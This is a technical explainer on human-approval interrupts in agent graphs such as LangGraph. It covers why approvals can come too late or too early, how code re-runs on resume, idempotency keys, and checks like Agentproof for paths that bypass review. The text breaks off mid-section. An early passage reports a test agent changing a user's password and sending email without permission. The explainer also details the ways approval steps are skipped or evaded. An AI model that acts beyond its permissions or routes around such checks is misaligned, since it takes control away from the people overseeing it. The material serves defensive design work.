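# Human approval in agent graphs: how interrupts come too late, are skipped or are faked

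## What is an interrupt in an agent graph, and what should it guarantee?

An agent graph is a program that runs an AI agent as a set of steps joined by permitted transitions. An interrupt pauses the graph, which saves its state and waits for outside input. Interrupts are often used for human approval. For example, when the agent proposes to pay a bill, delete a file or send a message, the graph can stop until a person approves, changes or rejects the action.

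LangChain, the company behind the agent-graph library LangGraph, distinguishes workflows, which follow code paths that a programmer fixed in advance, from agents, which define their own process and tool use. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as a loop. A language model writes out a thought about the situation, picks an action, receives an observation of the result, and begins again with that observation added to its context. The action is normally a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as a payment function) and gives its arguments (supplier, amount, bank account). The model only produces the request, and ordinary software reads it and carries it out. A pause is possible because developer-controlled code always stands between the model's request and its effect in the world.

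Without a pause at that point, an agent with legitimate access to an account can do things its user never wanted. Kumari, citing The Information, reports in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* that in Meta's internal tests, its consumer agent Hatch changed the password of an employee's health-tracking account and sent an email without permission. Hatch also reportedly moved travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task.

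### The parts of a graph

LangChain builds a graph from state, nodes and edges. The state is the data that all nodes share. Nodes are functions that read the state, do some work and return updates to it. Edges determine which node runs next. A normal edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge calls a routing function that receives the current state and returns the name of the next node. Two virtual nodes, START and END, mark where a run begins and stops.

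For example, an agent might pay a company's suppliers. A "read" node uses a language model to extract the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from the next invoice, and writes them into the state. A router, meaning the routing function on a conditional edge, sends invoices above $500 to a "review" node and the rest straight to a "pay" node. The review node is the approval step. It shows the proposed payment to a person and waits for a decision. After a payment, the agent reads the next invoice.

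| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| START | read | always |
| read | review | the amount is above $500 |
| read | pay | the amount is $500 or less |
| review | pay | the reviewer approves |
| review | END | the reviewer rejects |
| pay | read | always |

(A real version would also need a way to stop when the invoices run out. The example ignores this.)

A protected action is one that must not run without a person's approval. Here it is a payment above $500, because the company allows smaller ones without approval. But the same node makes both kinds of payment, and the only difference between them is the amount, which a language model read from a document.

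### One interrupt, from the call to the restart

LangGraph must save its state to pause and resume later. LangChain's *Checkpointers* defines a checkpoint as the state of a thread at a point in time, where a thread is the saved history of one sequence of runs. The checkpointer writes a checkpoint at the end of each "super-step", a round in which all the scheduled nodes run. It stores checkpoints under a thread identifier, a string that the caller supplies. Without this identifier, LangGraph cannot find the saved state and so cannot resume after an interrupt.

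Suppose now that an invoice for $1,200 arrives. In LangGraph the review node could look like this:

```python
def review(state):
    approved = interrupt({
        "question": "Pay this invoice?",
        "supplier": state["supplier"],
        "amount": state["amount"],
        "account": state["account"],
    })
    return Command(goto="pay" if approved else END)
```

The calling program, perhaps a web server in the accounts department, starts the graph under the thread identifier "invoices-42". The read node extracts the details and the router returns "review". The thread now holds three checkpoints: an empty one, one with the initial input, and one with the read node's output. The third checkpoint also lists review as the next node to run.

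When the review node calls `interrupt()`, the function raises a special exception rather than waiting to return, as LangChain's *Interrupts* explains. The exception travels out of the node to the LangGraph runtime, the layer that executes the steps, which catches it, saves the state and stops the run. Developers can prevent the pause by accident if they wrap the call in a catch-all error handler, because the handler catches the exception before it reaches the runtime.

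The **payload** is the data inside the call (question, supplier, amount, account). It goes back to the calling program, which has to turn it into something a person can read, such as a form, chat message or email. The reviewer therefore sees only the data that the developer included and the interface displays. If the developer had left out the account, the reviewer would be approving a payment without knowing where the money was going.

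After an interrupt, LangGraph waits indefinitely for a response, so an invoice that nobody looks at stays unpaid. Nothing has to keep running in the meantime if the checkpointer writes to a durable store such as a database. An in-memory checkpointer loses the pending request when the process ends.

The graph may change during a long wait, and a resumed run uses the saved state with whatever version of the graph the developer has compiled by then. According to LangChain, developers can add nodes and change edges while a thread is paused, but the run fails if they rename or remove the node that the thread is about to enter. If a reviewer approves Monday's payment request on Friday, the run may therefore continue on a graph that a colleague changed on Wednesday.

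To continue, the calling program invokes the graph again with the same thread identifier and a resume value, written `Command(resume=True)` for an approval. A different identifier would start a new thread with an empty state. The resume value becomes the return value of `interrupt()`, so `approved` in the code above is now true. LangGraph accepts any value that can be written as JSON, a common text format for structured data, so a reviewer can send back a corrected amount or a note as well as a yes or no. The resume call does not determine who may send the value.

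By default, LangGraph also does not check the type of value that comes back. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so an interface that returned the word "no" instead of `False` would still cause the $1,200 to be sent. Developers can guard against this with a typed response schema, which describes the expected answer and includes a true-or-false field for the decision. LangGraph then raises an error if the answer does not fit the schema, and the node can test that field. If developers supply the schema as a plain JSON Schema dictionary instead, an interface can use it to draw the right form, but LangGraph does not validate the answer.

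When the graph resumes, the node runs again from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped. This time `interrupt()` returns the stored answer instead of pausing. Any code before the call runs a second time, including code with effects outside the graph. If the review node belongs to a smaller graph that a node in a larger graph calls as a function, the calling node also runs again from its beginning.

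Because a node restarts after an interrupt, a node with several interrupts must call them in the same order each time. LangGraph matches answers to interrupt calls strictly by their order within the node. Suppose a review node calls `interrupt()` for each invoice in a list. If the first invoice drops off the list between the pause and the restart, the reviewer's approval of it is applied to the invoice that is now first. LangChain warns developers against such loops, and against skipping an interrupt call on some runs but not others.

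In the simple case, none of this arises. The review node receives `True` and routes to the pay node, which sends the payment.

Other frameworks besides LangGraph use this design. CloudWeGo's *Eino* documents a framework with the same sequence of interrupt, checkpoint and resume, but developers must write their own checkpoint storage. Strands Agents likewise raises an exception when it needs human input, and gives each interrupt an identifier so that the response can refer to it.

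### Interrupts in code and breakpoints on nodes

LangGraph also lets a developer list nodes under the settings `interrupt_before` or `interrupt_after`, and the run will stop before or after those nodes regardless of what the state contains. LangChain calls these static interrupts, and calls those that a node triggers with `interrupt()` dynamic. It offers static interrupts as breakpoints for debugging, to step through a graph one node at a time, and advises against using them for human review.

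The advice makes sense given how a static pause ends. The calling program invokes the graph with an empty input, and the run continues to the next breakpoint. The pause holds no question and has no place for an answer, so a reviewer who wanted to reject the $1,200 payment could only leave the run stopped or have someone edit the saved state by hand. A breakpoint set after the pay node would be worse, because it would stop the run after the money had gone. Developers can also pass these settings with each call instead of building them into the graph, and then the run pauses only if the call includes them.

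A static breakpoint before the pay node has the advantage of stopping every payment, whichever edge led there, whereas the interrupt call inside the review node stops only the payments that the router sent to review. A developer can get much the same effect from a dynamic interrupt by moving the call into the payment tool. LangChain describes this arrangement for an email tool, which pauses whenever the model invokes it, from any part of the graph. In the invoice example, the tool would then have to check the amount, or the accounts department would have to approve every payment, even a $20 bill.

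Zhu and colleagues argue that permission checks attached to single tools or applications are not enough when the agent chooses its path as it runs, and that the checks belong in the runtime. Their framework, SemaClaw, therefore requires explicit authorization in the runtime before high-risk operations. Their argument has some force for an agent with many tools, where one forgotten check is enough to let an action through. The placement of the checks matters less for a graph with a single payment tool, as long as nothing else in the program can move money.

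### What the pause should guarantee

LangGraph supplies the means to stop a run, store it and return a value to it. A company that relies on the review node wants considerably more than this. In plain words, it wants six things:

1. The pause comes before the effect. No money leaves the account until the reviewer has answered.
2. No path avoids the pause. Every route through the graph to a payment above $500 passes through an approval step, a property called coverage.
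3. A person answered. The value that resumed the graph came from someone entitled to give it, and not from the agent or some other program.
4. The approved action is the one that runs. The pay node uses the supplier, amount and account that the reviewer saw.
5. The decision takes effect. A rejected payment does not happen afterwards, and an approved payment does happen, within a set time, if it is still possible and valid.
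6. The reviewer could judge the request. They had the information, the time and the attention to tell a good invoice from a bad one.

A graph can meet any five of these guarantees and still fail on the sixth. For example, a review node may come before the payment on every path, send the request to an authenticated manager, and be followed by software that does exactly what the manager decides. But if the request shows only an invoice number, the manager has too little information to provide much oversight. In another graph, the request may be excellent and the manager careful, but the pay node rereads the amount from the state after the approval. If another node has changed the amount by then, the company makes a payment that the manager didn't approve.

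The guarantees also require different kinds of evidence. A developer can inspect the edges of a graph to see whether a path avoids review, and test whether a rejection stops a payment. But reading the code will not show whether a reviewer was able to judge a request, because that depends on the person doing the review.

Consumer products now come with similar promises. Meta has since released Hatch under the name Muse, and Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) tells users that the agent shows them exactly what it is about to do before it sends an email or buys something, and waits for their go-ahead. Purchases need approval every time, and each approval covers only what the user agreed to. This corresponds fairly closely to a pause before the effect, coverage for purchases, and a match between the approved action and the one that runs. For other tasks, users can let Muse act without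 asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. Meta also describes a separate security agent that checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. Meta does not explain in the statement how Muse confirms that the go-ahead came from the user. The statement is the company's account of its own design and includes no test results.

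## When does a request for approval come too late or too early?

A request for approval comes too late if any part of the action has already taken effect when the graph pauses. A rejection can then only start an attempt to undo what has been done. A request comes too early if the reviewer answers before the payee, the amount or some other important detail exists. In the invoice graph, the right moment is after the read node has extracted the supplier, amount and account, and before any code sends money.

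Some systems deliberately put the review after the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a common pattern, alongside approval before every consequential action and triggers that halt an otherwise autonomous agent in cases such as an irreversible operation. Later review is reasonable for a draft report that nobody else will read until the reviewer has seen it. It is misleading if the interface makes the review look like a request for permission. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security firm Wiz reported in July 2026 that one coding assistant wrote files to disk before its accept and reject buttons appeared.

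### Effects earlier in the same node

A developer can also make a request late by accident. Suppose the manager who reviews invoices wants to see the bank's fee, and the developer gets the fee by creating the transfer first:

```python
def review(state):
    transfer = bank.create_transfer(state["account"], state["amount"])
    approved = interrupt({
        "question": "Pay this invoice?",
        "supplier": state["supplier"],
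        "amount": state["amount"],
        "account": state["account"],
        "fee": transfer.fee,
    })
    return Command(goto="read" if approved else END)
```

If the bank carries out transfers as soon as a program creates them, the $1,200 is gone before the manager reads the question. When the manager answers, the review node restarts and creates a second transfer, so the company pays the invoice twice even if the manager rejects it.

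LangGraph repeats the code because it has no record of where the function stopped. A running Python function keeps its position and local variables in memory, and the exception that `interrupt()` raises discards both. The checkpoint holds the graph's state and the name of the next node, but no line number, so LangGraph can only call the function again from the start. Vanlightly (2025) explains that other frameworks for long-running processes, such as Temporal, Restate and DBOS, recover in much the same way, and that their outside effects must therefore be safe to repeat.

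In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony asked whether a node can detect that it is resuming. Anthony's team was seeing duplicate log lines, and some of its nodes did preparatory work that had to run exactly once before a person checked it. Another user, keenborder786, answered that LangGraph has no supported way to detect a resume and that the re-run is intentional. LangGraph keeps an internal flag, but it also sets the flag when it retries a failed node, so the flag doesn't show that a person has answered.

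### How often the code runs

Suppose a node contains k interrupts and the calling program answers them one at a time. The node runs once at the start and once after each answer, always from the top, so code before the first interrupt runs k + 1 times. Code just after interrupt i runs k + 1 − i times because i of the runs stop before reaching it, and only the code after the last interrupt runs once.

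The restart rule causes repeated payments in a node that works through a list of invoices, asking for approval of each one and paying it before moving to the next. With three invoices, all approved, the node makes the first payment three times, the second twice and the third once, for a total of six payments. A developer who checks only that each payment follows its own approval will miss the error, which occurs because the first two payments also come before a later pause. LangChain's example for its email tool has the same structure, with one node running the model's tool calls in a loop. If the model makes two email calls in one turn and a reviewer approves them one after the other, the restart rule implies that the first email goes out twice.

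Repeated questions cause a similar problem. A node might ask for an accounting code inside a `while` loop until the answer is valid. LangChain warns against this because the first resume replays one pass through the loop, the second replays two, and so on. By that count, n prompts cause 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 passes, which grows with the square of n, although LangChain calls the growth exponential. Ten prompts cause 55 passes, whereas doubling at every prompt would cause over a thousand. Code before the interrupt inside the loop runs n(n + 3)/2 times, or 65 times for ten prompts, because it also runs once before each new question.

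LangChain's fix is to call `interrupt()` only once in the node, save the error message in the state, and use a conditional edge to return to the same node. For each prompt, the code before the interrupt then runs twice and the code after it runs once.

### Mixed batches and parallel branches

A model can request several tool calls in one turn, some harmless and some that need review. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes ready-made approval code with two ways to handle these calls. In batched mode, the default, the agent pauses before any tool runs, and a single interrupt lists every call that needs review. In per-call mode, calls that need no review run immediately, and each of the others pauses separately. If the model asks to read some data, write a file and run a database command, the read can go ahead while the other two wait.

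Per-call mode runs unprotected calls without waiting for approval of the others, which saves time when a call only reads data. It is risky when a call looks harmless but makes sense only if the protected call succeeds. For example, an agent might ask in one turn to pay a supplier and to tell the supplier that the money is on its way. If only the payment needs approval, per-call mode sends the message before the manager has looked at the invoice. Batched mode holds the message until the manager answers, but can still send it if the manager rejects the payment. The developer should send the message from a node that runs only after the payment succeeds.

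LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release. It also warns that if a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their interrupts still appear as pending. Answering those interrupts again reruns the tools. The program should check every answer against its schema first, or send the answers one at a time.

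Parallel branches cause a related problem. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, another forum user, gui, wanted to run a check for malicious input alongside an agent and stop the agent if the check failed. According to the reply, an interrupt never cancels a branch running beside it, and a node that joins two branches runs only after both have finished. An ordinary exception does cancel the other branch, but only after the check fails, and by then some of the agent's output may have reached the user.

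A developer who starts the review and the payment in parallel cannot rely on the review to stop the payment. Even raising an exception cannot reverse a transfer that the bank has already accepted. If a check has to come before an action, the graph has to run them in sequence.

### Putting the effect after the answer

The faulty review node above is easy to repair if the bank can quote a fee without creating a transfer. The developer splits the work into three nodes:

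```python
def prepare(state):
    return {
        "fee": bank.quote_fee(state["account"], state["amount"]),
        "payment_id": str(uuid4()),
    }

def review(state):
    approved = interrupt({
        "question": "Pay this invoice?",
        "supplier": state["supplier"],
        "amount": state["amount"],
        "account": state["account"],
        "fee": state["fee"],
    })
    return Command(goto="pay" if approved else END)

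def pay(state):
    bank.create_transfer(state["account"], state["amount"],
                         key=state["payment_id"])
```

When the manager answers, LangGraph restarts the review node but doesn't rerun the prepare node, because a checkpoint already holds its result. A rejection ends the run before any code sends the bank a payment request. Anthony complained that splitting nodes feels like needless formality, which may be fair when the step only writes a log line, but adding a node is little work to safeguard a payment.

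The forum reply also suggested keeping everything in one node and writing a marker to the state, so that the node skips the finished work when it runs again. But a node's updates reach the state only when the node returns, and an interrupted node has not returned, so it would not find a marker from its own earlier run. An earlier node or an outside database has to supply the marker.

LangChain's *Durable execution* describes another way to avoid repetition. A developer can wrap an operation in a task. LangGraph then saves the result and, on resume, reads it back instead of repeating the operation. A transfer wrapped in a task before the interrupt therefore happens only once, but it still happens before the manager answers.

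### Making a repeated payment harmless

The pay node can also run twice. If the process crashes after the bank accepts the transfer but before LangGraph records that the node finished, LangGraph starts the node again on recovery. Even its strictest saving mode, which writes every checkpoint before the next step begins, leaves a gap between the bank's acceptance and the checkpoint.

The standard protection is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it changes nothing further. Setting an invoice's status to "pending" is idempotent, but adding a line to a payment log is not. A payment is idempotent if the program sends the same identifier, called an idempotency key, with every attempt at that payment, and the bank returns the earlier result when it receives the key again. The `payment_id` in the code above is such a key. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that returns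 the existing receipt if an identifier is repeated with the same content and rejects the request if the content differs.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a draft protocol that, without a stable key, can count the same charge twice. The service adds the charge to the amount spent before it responds, so if the response is lost, a retry can add the charge again. This finding comes from a mathematical model of the draft, because the code library under study did not implement that part.

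The source of the key also matters. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) advises against relying only on identifiers that the model supplies. A model that writes its request again may well write a new identifier too. The paper notes that keys derived from the request's content have the opposite fault, since they can suppress a legitimate repeat. Two real invoices for $1,200 from one supplier would look like a single payment.

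*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its keys from the agent, the type of action, the content and a time period. Next month's rent payment therefore gets a new key, but so does a retry that falls in the next period. If a service doesn't accept keys, the method retries only after checking that the action has not already succeeded, though according to the paper, simultaneous attempts may still produce duplicates.

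Human approval can take longer than an idempotency key lasts. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognizes repeated keys for 24 hours by default. If a developer puts an effect before the pause and relies on such a key, a manager who answers Monday's request on Friday triggers the effect again. Idempotency is therefore a good backup for the pay node, but it doesn't justify putting effects before the interrupt.

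### Preparing a draft and committing once

Paying an invoice may involve several changes, such as creating a supplier record, booking the expense and sending the money. If the graph makes these changes one by one and requests approval only before the last, a rejection leaves a supplier and an expense in the books for a payment that never happened. A better design prepares all the changes as a draft with no outside effect, shows the draft to the manager, and carries it out in one commit after approval.

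*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime along these lines, though not one built specifically for human approval. It holds back irreversible effects until the commit. If the run aborts, it drops unreleased effects and tries to reverse the rest where possible. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, Atomix improved recovery and kept irreversible actions from escaping early, provided the system had classified them correctly. Emails from a tool mislabelled as reversible, for example, could still go out early.

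Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, make the human decision a condition of the commit. Their main example is an agent that proposes a change to a company's code, which a person has to approve before it joins the protected version. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify which change she saw or which rules applied. In their design, the system therefore writes a record of the decision and the evidence behind it to a ledger that only accepts additions. A separate component, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the outside action. It acts only if four conditions hold:

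1. The path that the run took contains an approval of the kind required for that path.
2. The decision came under the same version of the rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The action matches a digital fingerprint of what the reviewer approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
4. If the system reused an old decision or applied an automatic rule, that reuse or rule passed its own checks.

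If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. The design depends on keeping the bank credential from the agent, which could otherwise pay an invoice without going through the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to each deployment to prevent that.

A valid approval record does not guarantee that the payment goes through. If the bank's service fails after the system has written the record, the adapter retries with an idempotency key derived from that record rather than from the model. Whether the payment happens exactly once still depends on the bank honouring the key.

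The evidence for the design is limited so far. In a test, the path checker correctly classified all 999 artificial plans, including plans with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval, or approval on only some branches. None of these plans contained a loop, but the invoice graph does, so its developer would have to unroll the loop, for example by treating each invoice as a separate transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter, and have not compared the design with an approval system in actual use.

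### When undoing cannot replace approval

Compensation is a new action, such as requesting a refund, that aims to reverse an earlier one. If it always worked, late approval would only be inefficient. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back from a saved copy, from external effects, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. Moving an invoice to the wrong folder is a local change, so a later review is good enough if nobody has acted on the mistake by then.

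A payment is different because the company no longer controls the money. A wrong supplier may refuse to return it, and a fraudster will have emptied the account. An email with confidential prices is worse, because no later message can make the recipient forget them. Even compensation that works can come too late, as when a database is restored after being missing for an hour. In all these cases, a person has to approve the action before the agent takes it.

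Designers cannot assume that an agent's actions can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any rollback mechanism. It also notes that external effects often cannot literally be undone, because the agent does not own what it has changed.

### Approval before the details exist

A request for approval can come too early to be of much use. Suppose the agent shows the manager a plan to read this month's invoices, pay those that are due and send confirmations, and the manager approves it before the agent has read any invoices. The manager has approved a kind of activity without seeing any supplier, amount or account, so the approval covers a fraudulent invoice as well as a real one.

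*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal, not a standard), treats a payment instruction as only a candidate until the system has fixed the amount, currency, beneficiary and several other details. One risk it covers is a planted document that leads an authorized agent to change either the beneficiary or the amount. Approval of an earlier plan would not catch such a change.

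Early approval also leaves legal doubt. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, considers agents that pay within limits the user set in advance, without approval of the specific transaction. Goodwin regards the question of who is responsible as largely settled between user and bank. Users who hand over their credentials are responsible for what follows, unless they had notified the bank of a revocation or the bank breached its own security procedures. Goodwin sees the real risk in disputes between the user and the platform that started the payment.

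Reusing an old decision is also a form of early approval, because the reviewer made it before the present action existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on 271,035 records of past human decisions, reusing a decision only when the recorded context matched exactly. Reuse would have avoided 0.9% of reviews for code changes and 72% for suggestions to writers, but in about 38% of those writing cases the person had decided differently. A rule that skipped review for short, apparently low-risk translations did worse, differing from the human decision in roughly 63% of the cases it added. Disagreement doesn't prove that the reused decision was wrong, and writers' tastes vary more than an accounts department's rules should, but a matching context was often a poor guide to what the person would decide.

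The manager can still approve Monday's plan, as long as the approval only lets the agent read and prepare. After the read node finishes, the agent can list each payment's supplier, amount and account, and the manager can approve or reject each one. Some amounts, such as a freight bill that depends on the final weight, aren't known until the work is done. For those, the manager can approve a named payee and a maximum, and the pay node can send any larger bill back for a new decision.

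## How can a graph route around its approval step, and how is that detected?

Even a well-timed approval request protects only the payments that pass through it. The invoice graph has a review node, but its router sends some invoices straight to the pay node. A developer can later create other ways around the review, for example by adding an error handler that jumps back to the pay node or by forgetting to remove a shortcut used in testing.

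To find a path that bypasses approval, the developer has to check coverage, meaning that every path to a protected action passes through an approval step. Checking only that the graph contains an approval step will not find the bypass, because even a graph with ten approval steps can have a path that avoids them all.

### The deletion test

A developer can't check coverage by listing the paths, because a graph with a loop has infinitely many. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a test that needs only one search:

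1. Delete every approval step, together with the edges into and out of it.
2. Search from START along the remaining edges. For each new node, record which node led to it.
3. If the search reaches a protected action, follow the records back to START. This gives a witness, a concrete path to the action with no approval on it.
4. If the search ends without reaching a protected action, the graph has coverage.

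The test works because a path that avoids every approval step uses none of the deleted nodes, so it survives the deletion. Conversely, any path that survives has no approval step on it. The search handles each node and edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. In Python it takes about twenty lines:

```python
from collections import deque

def find_bypass(edges, start, approval_steps, protected):
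    came_from = {start: None}
    queue = deque([start])
    while queue:
        node = queue.popleft()
        if node in protected:
            path = []
            while node is not None:
                path.append(node)
                node = came_from[node]
            return path[::-1]
        for successor in edges.get(node, []):
            if successor in approval_steps or successor in came_from:
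                continue
            came_from[successor] = node
            queue.append(successor)
    return None
```

Deleting the review node from the original invoice graph leaves three edges: START to read, read to pay, and pay to read. The function returns the path START, read, pay, which is the permitted route for invoices of $500 or less. The search ignores edge conditions, and one node makes both kinds of payment, so the test cannot distinguish a $20 bill from a $1,200 one. The alarm is still useful because a $1,200 payment would take the same path if the router returned the wrong name.

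The repair is to give small and large payments their own nodes:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| START | read | always |
| read | review | the amount is above $500 |
| read | pay_small | the amount is $500 or less |
| review | pay_large | the reviewer approves |
| review | END | the reviewer rejects |
| pay_small | read | always |
| pay_large | read | always |

Only pay_large is now a protected action. With the review node deleted, the search reaches read and pay_small and then stops, so the graph has coverage. This result is worth little if pay_small can also send $1,200, so that node needs its own check:

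```python
def pay_small(state):
    if state["amount"] > 500:
        raise ValueError("Payments above $500 need approval")
    bank.create_transfer(state["account"], state["amount"],
                         key=state["payment_id"])
```

(Whether the company should trust the amount in the state is a separate problem.)

A graph also passes the test if the protected action can't be reached at all. For example, if the developer forgets to connect review to pay_large, no path leads to a large payment, so no path avoids the review. Running the same search with the approval steps left in place shows whether each protected action is reachable.

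Operating-system researchers worked on the same problem before agent graphs existed. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) wanted to verify that the Linux kernel runs a security check before each controlled operation on files, sockets and similar objects. The part titled *Complete Mediation* sets out seven steps for each variable that holds such an object. Most of the steps trace the paths from where the variable gets its value to where the kernel uses it, and confirm that each path contains a check. One step looks for code that assigns a new object to the variable after the check, in which case the verification starts again from the new assignment.

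The deletion test has no equivalent of that step. A node between review and pay_large could replace the approved invoice with another, and every path would still pass through the review.

### When one approval serves two payments

Suppose the bank's service sometimes fails to respond, and the developer adds a retry node. An edge leads from pay_large to retry when there is no response, and another leads from retry back to pay_large. The graph now allows this path:

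START → read → review → pay_large → retry → pay_large

The graph still has coverage, because every path to pay_large passes through the review. But the path contains two payment attempts, and the manager approved only one payment. The second attempt is harmless if it has the same idempotency key as the first and the bank honours the key. If the retry node creates a new key, or a colleague later reuses the node to pay the next instalment, the company makes a payment that nobody approved.

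A stricter rule is that each payment uses up one approval. A finite automaton can express this. An automaton is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state in response to events. Here it has two ordinary states and an error state called "violation":

| Current state | After an approval | After a large payment |
|---|---|---|
| no approval available | approval available | violation |
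| approval available | approval available | no approval available |

Two approvals in a row still permit only one payment. If a manager approves several invoices together, the company would need a separate automaton for each invoice.

To find violations before the graph runs, the developer combines the graph with the automaton. The search now moves through pairs, each made up of a node and the automaton's state after that node has run. For the path above, the pairs are:

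| Node | State of the automaton |
|---|---|
| START | no approval available |
| read | no approval available |
| review | approval available |
| pay_large | no approval available |
| retry | no approval available |
| pay_large | violation |

An ordinary search never enters a node twice, so it would stop at retry. The combined search treats pay_large with an approval and pay_large without one as different places, so it follows the edge back to pay_large. The graph has seven nodes and the automaton two ordinary states, so the search meets at most 14 pairs before any violation. The normal loop from pay_large to read and on to the next invoice is not flagged, because a large payment on that loop has to go through review again.

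The approval event should be attached to the edge the graph takes when the reviewer approves, rather than to the review node. Otherwise a workflow that pays after a rejection would also pass the check.

The developer could fix the retry by sending it back through review, but the manager would then have to approve the same invoice again whenever the bank's service was slow. It is usually better to put the retry inside pay_large and repeat the request with the same key. The graph then has one payment step for each approval.

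### What Agentproof checks

Xavier and colleagues built these tests into a tool called Agentproof. It extracts graphs automatically from four frameworks, which describe their workflows quite differently. LangGraph developers declare nodes and edges. CrewAI takes a list of tasks and AutoGen an order of speakers in a group chat, while Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) nests agents inside other agents. Agentproof converts all of these into one kind of graph, with each node labelled as a tool, a language model, a router, a human step and so on. It then runs six structural checks:

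1. The start leads to every exit.
2. Every node that the start leads to can itself reach an exit.
3. No node other than an exit is a dead end.
4. Every edge out of a router is conditional.
5. The graph contains a human step.
6. Every tool node declares which tools it uses.

The fifth check tests only whether an approval step is present. An optional variant uses the deletion test to check coverage, and the developer must name the sensitive tools for it. A failed check generally comes with a witness path that shows the developer where the problem is.

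Agentproof also lets developers write rules about the order of events. These rules take seven forms, such as "this tool must never run" and "this must follow within three steps". Agentproof turns each rule into an automaton, which it can combine with the graph before deployment or run alongside the agent. At runtime, it can warn, block, halt or escalate when an event breaks the rule.

The automaton for `a -> F b` reports a violation only if a happens a second time before b, although the formula looks as if it requires b to eventually follow a. Xavier and colleagues give `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve` as a rule for approving software deployments, but under their definition an agent could deploy once without asking anyone and never break the rule. The form is still useful together with coverage. Coverage ensures that a review comes before the first payment, and `pay -> F review` ensures that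 another review comes before each later payment, so the two together amount to single-use approval.

### What the benchmark measures

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. They report structural defects in five (27%): two with dead ends, one with an unreachable exit, one with a badly formed router and one with an empty tool declaration. Ten (55%) violated a policy requiring human approval.

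The benchmark deliberately includes known mistakes, so these percentages show only that Agentproof can find them, and don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The 55% comes from the check for presence, which counts workflows with no human step at all, so it doesn't measure how often graphs route around a step they do have.

The figure is too high even as a count of missing approvals. Xavier and colleagues report 75% precision for this check, with one false positive, and exclude arguable cases from the calculation. If that calculation covers all ten workflows, only three were clear violations and six were arguable. For example, a brainstorming agent with no access to money or private data may not need an approver.

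The test of the ordering rules is somewhat more informative. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 rules and generated ten random runs of each workflow. Searching the graphs found every violation of the "never" and "must follow" rules that the random runs had exposed. It also found one that they had missed, where no human review took place after an email was drafted. A search can find a rare branch that testing happens not to trigger. All 15 rules fitted the seven available forms, but the same team wrote the rules and the forms.

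The checks are fast enough to run after every edit. On artificial graphs, the structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds for 1,000 and about 105 milliseconds for 5,000. Checking five ordering rules over a stream of 1,000 events took 4 milliseconds. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms are standard and that a short script could do any single check. Extracting an accurate graph from a real program is harder.

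The Agentproof paper suggests making the tool a compulsory build step that people editing the workflow cannot switch off. It could then catch both deliberate and accidental changes that route around an approval. The paper does not test the tool against anyone trying to evade its checks.

### When the graph does not match the program

A passed test is a guarantee about the extracted graph, and the running program may behave differently.

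The review node shown earlier picks its successor by returning `Command(goto=...)`, and its definition doesn't list the possible destinations. A tool that extracts only declared edges may miss such a transition, and the deletion test will then pass the graph even if the missing edge leads straight to a payment. LangChain's example approval node lists its destinations in its return type, which is a good habit to copy. Declaring destinations doesn't help if the read node calls the bank from its own code, because the payment then happens without any transition in the graph.

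**Misidentified nodes.** For LangGraph, Agentproof currently identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would therefore classify the review node as a language-model step, leave it in place during the deletion test and report a bypass that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a node called "human_readable_summary" never pauses, the test deletes it as an approval step and misses every unapproved path that runs through it. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's `interrupt_before` and `interrupt_after` settings instead. But these set debugging breakpoints, which LangChain advises against using for human review, and a node that calls `interrupt()` doesn't need either setting. Xavier and colleagues consider an explicit label from the developer the most reliable option.

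The extracted graphs matched hand-made ones in 27 test cases, with no missing or extra nodes or edges. But the test cases used simplified stand-ins for framework objects, so the result is weak evidence that extraction would be as accurate on large programs written in unusual ways.

The search can report infeasible paths because it assumes that a router can take any of its edges at any time. Suppose one router sends large invoices to review and small ones past it, both routes meet at a logging node, and a second router then sends large invoices to pay_large. The search reports a path that skips review and ends at pay_large, but no invoice can take it if both routers test the same unchanged amount. The assumption produces such false alarms but keeps the search from missing real paths. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often the false alarms occur. In this example, the alarm points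 to a fragile design, because someone could change the limit in one router and forget the other. Connecting review directly to pay_large, instead of through the second router, removes both the alarm and the risk.

Some frameworks let a program add agents or transitions while it runs, and a test from before the change no longer applies. Xavier and colleagues recommend repeating the test after each change or forbidding such changes. A paused LangGraph run can also resume on a newer version of the graph. The deletion test may not cover that run, because it searches from START and the run continues from where it stopped. For example, if someone adds a second approval step at a point the paused run has already passed, the run will never reach it.

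### Pauses lost in the code

A path can also pass through an approval step that fails to pause. The deletion test cannot detect this because it assumes that every approval step pauses.

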